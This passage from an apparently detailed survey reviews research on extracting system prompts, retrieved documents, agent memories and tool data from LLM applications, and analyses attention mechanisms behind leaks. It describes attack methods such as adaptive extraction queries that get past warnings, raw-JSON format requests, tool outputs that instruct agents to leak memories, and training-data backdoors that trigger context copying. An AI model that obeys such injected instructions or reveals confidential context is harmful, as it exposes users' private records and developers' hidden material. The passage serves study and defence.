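*Just Ask* reports an even higher success rate, 100% on 41 commercial models. Its agent, which chooses each strategy based on the results of earlier attempts, accessed the models in January 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Twelve of the models had closed weights, 23 had open weights, and six were versions that other groups had trained further. A single request for the model to reflect on itself was enough for 33 of the 41, while the other eight took several turns.

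"Success" here does not mean a match with a real prompt. The agent gave each model a consistency score, which averages the embedding similarity of repeated attempts with one strategy and that of attempts with different strategies. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction. The developers chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of scores, and the result changes a good deal if it moves:

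| Minimum consistency score | Models counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

A stricter threshold would not solve the underlying problem, because the two generic self-descriptions in the worked example scored 0.891, higher than most of the models in the test. It is also unclear how the developers obtained some of the scores. The appendix describes a single attempt on MiniMax M2.1 with no further validation, yet the results table lists scores for both kinds of agreement for that model, and calculating either kind requires at least two replies.

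*Just Ask* sorts the extracted texts by quality. Only one (2%), from Grok, was verbatim. Another 29% were strong semantic matches, with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak semantic matches, with little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. For most of the models there was no real prompt to compare the text with, so these categories describe how detailed the texts are. Counting only verbatim and strong semantic matches as successes would give a rate of about 32%, or 13 of 41 models.

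Another reason for doubt is that 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. The output of StepFun's Step3 named StepFun as its developer under one strategy, DeepSeek under three others and OpenAI under a fifth. *Just Ask* attributes such errors to training on the output of other companies' models, which is plausible. If that is right, at least part of the extracted text came from what the model had learned in training, not from a prompt.

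### Did these models have a hidden prompt?

A company's chat app adds a system prompt to every conversation, while API customers normally supply their own or leave it out. Anthropic states that its updates to the Claude apps' prompts do not apply to the API. The Claude app's prompt was therefore probably absent when the agent questioned Claude Opus 4.5.

The log of that attack fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the first request by describing its identity and principles, but denied having a document it could quote. *Just Ask* counts this as a partial success, and a later five-turn conversation as a full success because the model gave a comprehensive account of its behaviour. If the model had no system prompt, its denial was correct, and the agent had extracted a description of the model's training.

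The result of the attack on GPT-5.2-codex is also hard to verify. Over 11 turns, the agent moved from general questions about the design of AI systems to a request for a complete template, presented as a fictional example. *Just Ask* treats the template as a reflection of the real prompt's structure, but a capable model could write a convincing one from general knowledge, and the researchers had no original prompt to compare it with.

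Models reached through an API may also have hidden text in their context. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly, both with and without a system prompt of his own. Another user extracted a short text containing the date and a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison thought this text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. The correct date is good evidence that OpenAI was adding something to the context, but it doesn't show what else was added.

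Some of the 41 models may therefore have hidden text while others have none. A useful control would be to run the same agent on open models with no system prompt and see how often the consistency score still reaches 0.7. *Just Ask* does not report such a test. It reports a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt as conversations went on, but that comparison needs a real prompt, so it cannot show what score a model without one would get.

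### Checks on Grok and Claude Code

The best support for *Just Ask* comes from two systems whose prompts are available elsewhere. The text it extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had an embedding similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published. That is no higher than the score for the two generic self-descriptions, but the details are more convincing. The extracted text had the same special tag around its policy section, the same principle of "maximal truthfulness" and specific information about xAI's products. A model would be unlikely to guess all of these, although it could have seen some of xAI's published prompts in training.

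Claude Code was a case study separate from the 41. Its main agent output its instructions in response to a plain request, then helped get its subagents to output theirs. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. The text extracted from the subagent that explores a user's files had a similarity of 0.94 to Piebald's copy from the software package. Both versions banned creating, modifying or deleting files, in slightly different words.

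These checks show that the agent can recover the content of a real prompt, but neither system resisted much. *Just Ask* describes Grok as the most transparent model it tested, and Claude Code complied with the first request. These successes are therefore weak evidence about models that gave only general principles or that produced a text after many turns of persuasion.

The third kind of support in *Just Ask* is less persuasive. The paper reports that 91% of the extracted texts state an explicit order of priority among instructions, as OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy would predict, but its results table records such an order for only 12 of the 41 models. Models also learn about priorities in training, so they could describe an order without reading it in a prompt.

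A later test on five working assistants had more modest results. Two of them, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are coding tools with public source code, so the developers could compare the extracted text with the original. The agent scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI but only 0.671 on Codex CLI. The prompt-inversion method, which guesses a prompt from a model's output, scored about the same (0.673) on Claude Sonnet 4 in the controlled test. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but the text extracted from Codex CLI may be little more than a summary of what the tool does. The three closed assistants (Cursor, Perplexity and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool) scored between 0.621 and 0.680.

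### Named chatbots from 2023 to 2025

Zhang and colleagues made some of the earliest careful extractions from named products. They asked chatbots to give their instructions in another language, then translated the replies back into English. This can get around a filter that looks for the prompt's English wording. It also provides a way to check the extracted text, because translations from several languages should agree. The method produced consistent texts from Bing Chat, Bard, ChatGPT and Claude 3.

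Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its prompt. An extraction query worked in Japanese but failed in English, probably because Microsoft's filter blocked replies that matched the prompt. The translated text appeared accurate apart from small translation errors, but Microsoft had not published the original prompt.

The prompt extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet could be compared with a version of the Claude 3 prompt that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had made public in early March 2024. The extraction dates from nine days after that version. The extracted prompt mostly matched it closely, but lacked three sentences on controversial views and stereotypes and had an extra one saying that the model could not open links or videos. The same differences appeared in extractions through several languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, though a separate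 prompt for Sonnet would also explain the differences. In either case, the model had probably reproduced its instructions accurately, but a simple comparison with the public text would have counted the differences as errors.

OpenAI partly confirmed an extraction in 2025. In April, people who had extracted ChatGPT's prompt noticed that OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one to avoid flattery. Willison (2025) described the change in a blog post and later added that OpenAI had confirmed it. OpenAI said the new prompt was a temporary fix while it withdrew a model update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. This statement supports the reported change, but not every sentence of the extracted text.

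Leaks have also helped show what official publications leave out. When Anthropic published the main prompts for Claude 4 in May 2025, Willison examined them alongside leaked tool instructions that the company had not included. Nearly a year later, writing about Claude Opus 4.7, Willison noted that the tool descriptions were still missing from the published prompts and that users could get them by asking Claude. Models rarely refuse to reveal their prompts in such cases because the companies seem to make little effort to prevent disclosure.

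### Claude in 2026

Claude is one of the easier chatbots to check because Anthropic publishes its prompts. *Case Study*, an online presentation, compares texts extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in January and February 2026 with the official versions. It reports a high match rate for the section on Claude's behaviour, with differences mainly in product information and the knowledge cutoff date. The Opus 4.6 text was extracted one day after the published prompt's date, so the model could not have learned the published version in training, though it could have found it through a web search. "High match rate" is also less informative than a figure for the share of text recovered.

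Security companies report more dramatic results, often with less evidence. Adversa AI's *Revealing Claude 4.6 system prompt* reports extracting full prompts from Claude 4.5 and 4.6 in February 2026, with the 4.6 prompt about 15,000 tokens long. The company says its method for 4.5 failed on 4.6 until it added further techniques. It offers both texts for download, which would let others check them, but does not compare them with the sections Anthropic had already published. Public collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* cover many more products and are useful for finding prompts, but a text's inclusion does not show that it is genuine.

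There is little well-checked evidence on the models of late 2026. The clearest case is a partial one from September, described in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). Willison noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation. When he asked the model about the tool, it gave detailed rules for using it, including when to warn the user. According to the model, these rules came from a separate block of instructions, one of several that Anthropic added for features such as memory and web search.

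If the account is accurate, and there are good reasons to think it is, this is at least a semantic leak. The previous model's published prompt mentioned the same tool, and Anthropic says it does not publish the versions of the prompt used in many chats. But Anthropic has not released the block Fable 5.1 described, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model reproduced the block's rules, paraphrased them or filled in some of the details itself.

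## Tests on retrieved documents, memories and tool results

A system prompt is much the same in every request, so an attacker who extracts it once has all of it. Retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results change from one question to the next, and an application may hold thousands of them but put only a few in the context window at a time.

### How documents reach the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application prepares its documents in advance and searches them again for every question:

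1. It splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one.
2. When a user sends a question, it computes an embedding of the question.
3. A search program called the retriever compares this embedding with the stored ones and picks the closest passages, often somewhere between three and ten.
4. The application joins the system prompt, these passages and the question into one request.
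5. The model replies to the whole request.

The model receives only the passages that the retriever fetches from the store. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, point out that an attacker therefore has to get the retriever to fetch new passages and the model to repeat them. Achieving one can make the other harder, because the retriever searches with the attacker's whole message, and a long instruction to copy text can pull every search towards the same few passages.

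The difficulty of extraction also depends on what the attacker wants. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes targeted attacks, which seek particular information, from untargeted ones, which try to extract as much of the document store as possible. An attacker who wants a particular document can describe it and may need only one good query.

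For an untargeted attack, suppose that the library's chatbot searches 1,000 letters from readers and fetches ten per query. Copying them all would take at least 100 queries. If each query fetched ten letters at random, and the model repeated a fetched letter with probability s, the expected share recovered after n queries would be

share = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × s)ⁿ

because each letter has a 1% chance of being fetched each time. Real searches are not random, and queries on similar subjects keep bringing back the same letters. The last two columns of the table therefore assume that the attacker's queries can reach only 300 of the letters.

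| Queries | All within reach, model always repeats | All within reach, model repeats half the time | 300 within reach, model always repeats | 300 within reach, model repeats half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 634 | 394 | 290 | 244 |
| 300 | 951 | 778 | 300 | 298 |

An attacker can make up for a model that often fails to repeat the text by sending more queries, but that won't extract most of the store if the queries never reach it.

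### Early tests on open models and custom GPTs

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They filled the retrieval store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each query combined an unrelated question, to make the retriever fetch text, with a plain request to copy that text.

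They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap from 0 to 100 and uses the longest common subsequence, as token recall does. Qwen1.5-72B scored 99.2, SOLAR-10.7B scored 46.1, and the other eight models scored between 70 and 90. These scores compare each reply with the passages the retriever fetched, so they measure only how well the model repeated those passages.

Within the Llama-2-chat family, the score rose with size, from 80.4 at 7B to 83.6 at 13B and 89.6 at 70B. Zhang and colleagues had found the same order for system prompts. Size predicted the score less well across families, since the larger SOLAR scored well below both 7B models. Instruction training mattered much more than size. In four pairs of models, the instruction-trained version scored about 66 points higher on average than the version without that training.

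Familiar text also leaked more easily. When Qi and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles with the Harry Potter novels, which the models had probably seen in training, the Llama-2-chat scores rose by 6 to 12 points. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis about familiar prompts, although novels also differ from encyclopedia articles in other ways.

The researchers then tested custom GPTs, which can search files that their builders upload. The plain request failed on these. But the GPTs revealed their system prompts, which named the file-search tool, and a new request that used this name worked. In March 2024 the researchers used it to extract text from the files of all 25 GPTs they tried, 17 with one query and eight with two. A typical query returned about 750 words. The leaked prompts helped the researchers get text from the files, which is the kind of follow-on risk that OWASP's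 2026 list describes.

With 100 queries, Qi and colleagues recovered 42% of a 77,000-word novel from one GPT and 3% of the 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from another. More text came from Wikipedia, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel. The percentage depends heavily on the size of the store, because 100 queries at 750 words each could return at most 75,000 words, less than 5% of the Wikipedia collection. The attacker also had an advantage with the novel, because the questions covered each of its chapters.

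GPTs-Filtor, a larger survey cited by He et al., found a lower rate for custom GPTs, identifying file leakage in 618 of 1,331 (46%). The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records.

### The wording of a plain request

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three plain extraction queries from earlier papers on three small models. The retriever supplied three medical passages for each query, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained at least one of them. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across four sets of medical questions.

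| Query | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the context, after an agreeable opening | 0–1.0% | 9.2–17.4% | 11.8–37.0% |
| Repeat the context | 0–0.2% | 31.6–45.2% | 17.6–52.0% |
| Copy everything before a stated point | 0–0.4% | 59.0–73.2% | 61.8–88.6% |

All three queries ask for the same thing, but on Llama the rate ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% on one set of questions depending only on the wording. Gemma hardly leaked, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its being less responsive to such instructions. This protection comes from a limitation of the model, so a builder who switches to a more capable one could lose it.

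Ordinary further training on medical questions lowered Llama's average overlap score by about a third, perhaps because the model had learned to give medical answers whatever the user asked. Qwen's average fell by only 5%, and some individual success rates went up.

### Models that someone has tampered with

Training can also make models leak more. Peng and colleagues added altered examples to the training data, at a rate of 5%. Each altered example contained some passages, a question and a trigger word, and its target answer was a copy of the passages. A model trained on such examples learns to copy its context whenever the trigger appears. A hidden behaviour planted this way is called a backdoor. With the trigger, the average success rate of extraction from Gemma rose from almost nothing to 94.1%.

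The tampering also made Gemma leak more without the trigger. On one set of questions, the three plain queries succeeded at most 1% of the time on the original model and between 16% and 19% of the time on the altered one. Training raises the probability of the target answer's tokens, and here those tokens were always copied from the context. Peng and colleagues suggest that this strengthened a general tendency to repeat retrieved text, even when requests didn't contain the trigger.

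In a separate check on Llama, the altered model answered 54.4% of medical questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for a model trained on clean data. A builder who tested only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the change. The attacker must be able to add examples to the training data, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so the attack mainly concerns builders who use models or training data from strangers.

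### Commercial models

Few of the early attacks addressed both of the attacker's problems. An extraction query, as He and colleagues divide it, has three parts. The retrieval trigger is text on some subject that makes the retriever fetch new passages. The extraction instruction tells the model to repeat what it received. The jailbreak operator rewrites that instruction so that the model will not refuse it.

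Their own attack, SECRET, improves all three. One language model proposes versions of the instruction and another scores the target's replies. In a test on Gemini, this took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average. SECRET then sends random passages of public text until one retrieves a new document. It blends that document with other text to find similar documents, and returns to random passages when it stops finding any.

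He and colleagues tested four models that were current in early 2025 but have since been replaced. The store held 1,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, and the retriever fetched ten per query. A document counted as extracted only if the copy was nearly exact. The table gives the share of the store recovered after 300 queries, with and without a warning in the system prompt. The plain request is the one Qi and colleagues used on open models, and RAG-Thief is an earlier adaptive attack.

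| Attack | Warning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No | 11.1% | 5.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Plain request | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |
| RAG-Thief | No | 0% | 25.0% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
| RAG-Thief | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECRET | No | 36.5% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| SECRET | Yes | 34.0% | 48.1% | 45.7% | 49.4% |

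The warning stopped the two older attacks almost everywhere but barely affected SECRET, which had searched for an instruction that would get past the warning. A developer who tested the warning only against the older attacks would have thought it nearly perfect.

Refusals do not explain all of the low rates. Without the warning, Claude refused none of RAG-Thief's queries, yet the attack recovered nothing. Claude may have answered in its own words, which a test for near-exact copies would miss. (The paper's text says that Claude refused nearly all of the earlier attacks even without a warning, but its results table gives refusal rates between 0% and 45%.)

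SECRET met almost no refusals but still recovered less than half of the store. Fetching entries at random would have reached about 95% of it after 300 queries, so the retriever was probably the main obstacle. Another test on GPT-4o mini separates the effect of refusals from that of retrieval. A plain instruction with random text recovered nothing because the model refused every time. A better instruction with random text recovered 32.5%, and the full attack recovered 54.2%.

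He and colleagues also ran SECRET on the same models with no documents attached, and it extracted nothing from the store. This control, which *Just Ask* lacked, makes it very unlikely that the models were reproducing training data.

Results on a newer model vary just as widely. In *LeakDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on RAG, one attack scored 88.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3 on the same collection of Enron emails. Another attack, RAG-Thief, scored 64.4% on DeepSeek-V3, so testing with only the first attack would have made that model look fairly safe.

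### Stored memories

Many agents save records of past tasks and fetch similar ones to help with a new request. If users share one memory, one user's request can bring another user's records into the context window. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents running GPT-4o, one for querying medical records and one for online shopping. Each agent had 200 stored requests, and the attacker sent 30 queries.

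| Agent | Records fetched per query | Different records fetched | Different records extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Shopping | 3 | 27 | 26 |

The agents revealed nearly every record they retrieved, but their searches often returned the same records. Random retrieval would have returned about 91 different records for the medical agent and 73 for the shopping agent, so this repetition protected far more records than the model did. Adding records to the medical agent's memory also reduced the share that leaked, though the number rose. The same number of queries extracted 31 records from a memory of 50 (62%) and 59 from a memory of 500 (12%).

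The shopping agent acts on a website and does not write replies, so the attacker asked it to put the stolen records somewhere visible, such as the site's search box. When the queries left out this request, the number of extracted records fell from 26 to 6.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree in *Isolated but Exposed* that giving each user a separate memory stops one user from extracting another's records, but they found that an agent can still leak a user's records through its tool calls. Agents often include remembered details in these calls, and may, for example, send a medical condition to a service that books appointments. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning text that tells the agent to include more of them.

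In the agents Gao and colleagues studied, the text that a tool returns also determines which memories the application fetches next, so the tool can steer the search by changing the subject of its replies. They send the instruction once, so that it stays in the conversation, and after that return only short phrases on different subjects. Repeating the long instruction in each reply would make every search fetch much the same memories.

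On agents running GPT-5-mini, the attack recovered 80% of a user's records when the user could call the tool without limit, and 47% when the user called it only 20 times. The agent leaks the records in its messages to the tool, so the user may not see the leak, and a test that examined only the agent's replies to the user would miss it.

### Other users' data without a persuasive query

Private records sometimes leak because the application makes them accessible to the wrong person. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study, MemLeak, that traced leaks between users to a shared search that returned other users' entries. Tran and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed the contents of a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

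*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured leaks between groups of agents that shared a memory service. About 44% of searches from outside a group returned a record that belonged to it. Agents could always retrieve a record by its identifier, even when they should not have had access, because the program checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After that check was fixed, none of 36 forbidden requests succeeded. This fault and its fix were both in ordinary code, so training a model to resist extraction would not have helped.

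### The data behind a tool

When an agent consults a database or search index through a tool, it first decides which tool to call and then writes its own, usually shorter, search request instead of passing the attacker's words straight to the retriever. It may choose the wrong tool, or reduce a detailed description of symptoms to the word "headache" and get the same records as before.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, built an attack, ToolSiphon, to get past these two obstacles. Its queries look like ordinary questions but use phrases that fit the target tool better than other tools. They also reuse names and identifiers from earlier replies, because the agent tends to keep these when it shortens a request.

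The ToolSiphon attack was tested on an agent running Gemini 3 Flash with ten tools. The targeted tool held 200 records, and the attacker had 200 queries, a generous allowance of one per record. Averaged over six datasets, ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records when the attacker had rough descriptions of the other tools and 66.3% when it did not. With the number of queries fixed, the share recovered held up for stores of up to 500 records but declined at 700 and 1,000.

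An agent is supposed to give out information from its tools, which makes it hard to say where use ends and extraction begins. Zang and colleagues therefore sent ordinary medical questions to the same health tool:

| Queries | Number | Records recovered | Overlap with the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from medical exams | 200 | 41% | 22% |
| Questions from medical exams | 1,000 | 53% | 21% |
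| ToolSiphon | 200 | 82% | 87% |

Answers to ordinary questions drew on a large part of the stored records but repeated little of their wording. ToolSiphon reached twice as many records and recovered most of their text.

A system prompt telling the agent to reject extraction attempts helped only moderately. The share of records recovered fell from 82% to 58% on the health data and from 74% to 63% on the legal data. A similar warning had nearly stopped Wang and colleagues' best query for extracting GPT-4's system prompt. But that query openly asked for something forbidden, whereas ToolSiphon's questions are ones the agent is meant to answer.

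Limiting access worked better. ToolSiphon could not recover records that the attacker's account had no permission to read. But Zang and colleagues found that 56% of 4,626 publicly available tools had no permission controls of their own.

### The Quarkslab case

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the security company Quarkslab in late November, describes a pre-release test of a customer's support assistant that protected its system prompt but not the rest of its context. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, including through disguised requests and fake records of its own activity, and all of them failed.

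The testers then stopped asking for information about the assistant and asked for its answers in a different format. The second such attempt, the 131st overall, produced the first leak. They asked a normal support question and requested raw JSON instead of prose, and the assistant returned the tool's output unchanged. With further requests they obtained the tool calls and their arguments, internal procedures for support staff, and the verdicts of the program that screened messages for safety, but they never obtained the system prompt.

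El Yadini explains that the assistant was instructed to guard against certain questions, but nothing checked its output. This fits Sahu and colleagues' results with requests for unusual formats. El Yadini recommends filtering the output.

The Quarkslab case shows that an assistant can resist every attempt to extract its system prompt and still reveal other hidden text. A developer who tested only the system prompt would have approved this assistant, as would a tester who gave up after 100 attempts. The case doesn't show how common the problem is, because Quarkslab did not know which model its customer used, and security companies have more reason to write about tests that succeed. The public demonstration is a mock-up that Quarkslab built with GPT-4.1-mini to reproduce the findings, so it illustrates how the leak works but is not evidence of how often such leaks happen.

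### Documents and system prompts compared

The Quarkslab case doesn't clearly show that documents are easier to extract than system prompts, because the attempts differed. Most of the failed attempts asked the assistant about itself, while the successful ones asked about its work in another format. Qi and colleagues extracted both the prompt and text from the files of every GPT they tested in 2024, so their test could not have detected a difference in how easy the two are to extract.

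Agarwal and colleagues put instructions and documents in the same prompt and attacked both at once, which is a fairer way to compare them. But their main leak rate counts a leak of either, so it doesn't show which leaks more often. Instructions and documents also aren't always separate, since Yang and colleagues found material from private documents in leaked prompts.

There is evidence that system prompts and retrieved documents call for different attacks. PLeak, which Hui and colleagues designed to extract system prompts, was largely ineffective when He and colleagues tried it on retrieved documents. PLeak's optimisation does not help a retriever find new documents. A low score for a prompt-extraction attack is therefore weak evidence that an application's documents are safe.

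## What happens inside a model when it leaks

A model reproduces a system prompt or a retrieved document by copying tokens from earlier in its context window. Researchers can study this copying directly only in models with public weights, because they need to read the numbers the model computes before and during its reply. Most of this work uses models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### How models copy

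Models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from the text so far. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a weight and draws most on the tokens with the highest weights.

The model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers called a hidden state. From these vectors it computes a query vector q for its current position (unrelated to an extraction query), and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token. The score of token i measures how well its key matches the query vector, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

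score sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) ÷ √d

weight aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here d is the number of entries in the key vector, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Every layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned way of computing q, k and v. A model with about 7 billion parameters has roughly 1,000 heads in total.

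Some heads, called induction heads, specialise in copying. Suppose that the library's system prompt contains the name "Penrose", which the model splits into "Pen" and "rose", and that the reply has reached "Mrs Pen". An induction head gives a high weight to the "rose" in the prompt, because it follows "Pen" there, and makes "rose" more likely to come next. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, and the induction head gives a high weight to tokens whose record matches the current token. Once "rose" is in the reply, the same heads can make the token that followed it in the prompt more likely, and so on to the end of the prompt.

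Models need this ability to quote a passage, correct one word in a paragraph or reuse a variable name in a program. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) describes a related group called retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from the context and are crucial when a model reasons step by step. Leaking uses the same ability on text the developer wanted to hide, so the developer can't simply remove the ability.

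### Copying words and copying meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models can copy in two ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads carry the meaning of a whole word. The researchers tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by replacing the output of selected heads with its average value, which effectively switches them off.

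With the token heads switched off, the models could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate a list of words. With the concept heads off, they got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy. They could copy ordinary English words either way. The results were less clear for Pythia, the oldest model. With 32 token heads off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was given to copy. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop, wrote a one-line program that did the same thing.

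The experiment didn't use hidden prompts, but it suggests that verbatim and semantic leaks rely on partly different heads. A password is close to a string of random tokens, so a model probably needs its token heads to reveal it. It could reveal a rule about library loans using either kind of head. Token copying doesn't depend on the text making sense, which may also explain why the models that Liang and colleagues tested could reproduce tool descriptions full of web addresses and generated keys.

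Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, argue that repeated text can be trusted because it comes from the context and not from what the model learned in training. They gave three small models incomplete facts, such as "The capital of France is", and asked them either to complete each one or to repeat it. They then added random noise to the vector of one noun at a time. On one set of facts, the average probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the correct output fell from 92% to 40% when it was completing the facts, but only from 75% to 69% when it was repeating them. Replacing some of the damaged vectors inside the model with clean ones restored much of its ability to complete the facts and had little effect on repeating.

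The experiment's evidence is limited because Peng and colleagues never damaged the token that the model had to copy. They checked only the first token of the repeated sentence and added noise only to later ones. One model, Qwen2, also behaved differently on a second set of questions, where noise raised its repetition score from 53% to 71%. The researchers think Qwen2 could not distinguish an instruction to repeat the question from one to answer it. Even if repetition always draws on the context, a model asked for its prompt could still invent one.

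### Links between a prompt and its copy

Liang and colleagues looked for signs of copying in actual leaks. For each attention head, they measured the attention linking every token of the system prompt to the token at the same position in the reply. They combined these values with a geometric mean, which a single very weak link can lower sharply. They compared three cases in which the model reproduced the prompt exactly with three in which it reproduced none of it.

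When extraction succeeded, 8 to 10 heads scored far higher than the rest. They were largely the same heads for different prompts, and all were in layers after the first three. The links form a diagonal line on a map of the attention weights because the reply repeats the prompt one token at a time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model acquires these heads in its initial training and that certain requests activate them. The heads may be token induction heads, but a map of attention weights isn't enough to establish that.

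The comparison helps explain how a model copies its prompt once it has started, but it does little to explain why some attempts get it to start. When a model refuses, its reply contains no copy of the prompt, so there are no matching tokens to link. Any successful copying would probably produce the same diagonal line, even if the user had made a harmless request to repeat a poem.

Liang and colleagues suggest that removing these few heads could stop a model from reproducing its prompt, but they did not test this. In Feucht and colleagues' experiment, models could still paraphrase after their copying heads were switched off, so a model without these heads might leak a paraphrase of its prompt instead of the exact text. Removing the heads might also make the model worse at editing and coding. Verbatim copying might even continue after the removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of the much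 older GPT-2 Small, describes "backup heads" that take over the work of a head that researchers have switched off.

### Attention on the protective instruction

Yang and colleagues investigated why instructions not to reveal a prompt so often fail by measuring how much of a model's attention goes to the instruction and how much to the extraction query.

They ran each of the three small models from their benchmark on 200,000 cases, covering every combination of 10 of the benchmark's system prompts, all 200 extraction queries, and 100 protective instructions written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also judged the replies, counting an attack as successful only if the model explicitly revealed the prompt and as failed only if it clearly refused.

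Their main measure is the defence attention ratio:

ratio = A_def ÷ (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to each token of the protective instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the extraction query. If the instruction's tokens receive 0.01 each and the query's tokens 0.03, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Both are per-token averages, so a query's length alone does not lower the ratio.

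In all three models, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift, which they define as a shift of attention from the instruction to the query as the model writes its reply. But the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. Because they mainly compared successful attacks with failed ones, their results are better evidence that the two differ from the start than that attention shifts during a reply.

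### From scores to attention weights

Yang and colleagues then looked for where in the calculation the query gains its advantage. At each stage, they averaged the size of a quantity over the query's tokens and over the instruction's tokens. They subtracted the instruction's average from the query's and divided the difference by the sum of the two. The result is zero when the averages are equal and positive when the query's is larger.

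| Stage | Quantity compared | Advantage of the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden states | Size of the vectors that represent the tokens | Close to zero |
| 2. Keys | Size of the key vectors | Small |
| 3. Scores | Scores of zero or above | Clear |
| 4. Weights | Attention after softmax | Largest |

They attribute the gap in scores to meaning. The model is generating a response to the user, so its query vector tends to match the keys of the user's words more closely than those of the protective instruction.

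Softmax can then widen the gap, because it turns a difference between scores into a ratio between weights. If one token scores 4 and another scores 2, the higher score is twice the lower one, but the ratio of their weights is

exp(4) ÷ exp(2) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4

If the window held only these two tokens, the weights would be 88% and 12%. A gap of 4 would make them 98% and 2%, and a gap of 0.1 would make them 52.5% and 47.5%.

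The averages that Yang and colleagues report for successful attacks are much closer to that last case. They also derive an approximate formula for the resulting attention, which ignores tokens with negative scores:

attention to query ÷ attention to instruction ≈ exp(μ_A − μ_D) × (ρ_A ÷ ρ_D)

This version of the formula applies when the query and the instruction are the same length. Here μ is the average non-negative score, ρ is the share of tokens with a non-negative score, and A and D stand for the query and the instruction. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

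| Model | Share of non-negative scores (query, instruction) | Average of those scores (query, instruction) | Predicted ratio of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5%, 1.4% | 0.335, 0.242 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6%, 3.3% | 0.727, 0.631 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.7%, 5.8% | 0.616, 0.523 | 1.6 |

By this calculation, the query would receive only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much attention as the instruction, which is hardly enough to make the model ignore the instruction. But a few tokens in the query could have scores far above the average, and softmax would amplify those much more. If so, the query's advantage comes from those tokens and not from the small general difference in the table.

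The formula may also leave out too much by ignoring query tokens with negative scores. For Llama-2-7B, about 15 in every 1,000 query tokens have a non-negative score. If the other 985 each scored −2, they would together receive about six times as much attention as those 15. The formula works only if the negative scores are much lower than −2, and the published averages do not include negative scores.

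The table also covers only successful attacks. Models may favour the user's latest message in much the same way when they refuse or when the user asks a harmless question, so the figures can't show that this small advantage distinguishes leaks from refusals.

### Does attention cause the leak?

A low ratio is correlated with leaking but does not necessarily cause it. A model that is about to comply with a request may attend more to the request, and one that is about to refuse may attend to the rule it is applying. Some earlier step could determine the outcome, and the attention weights would only reflect it.

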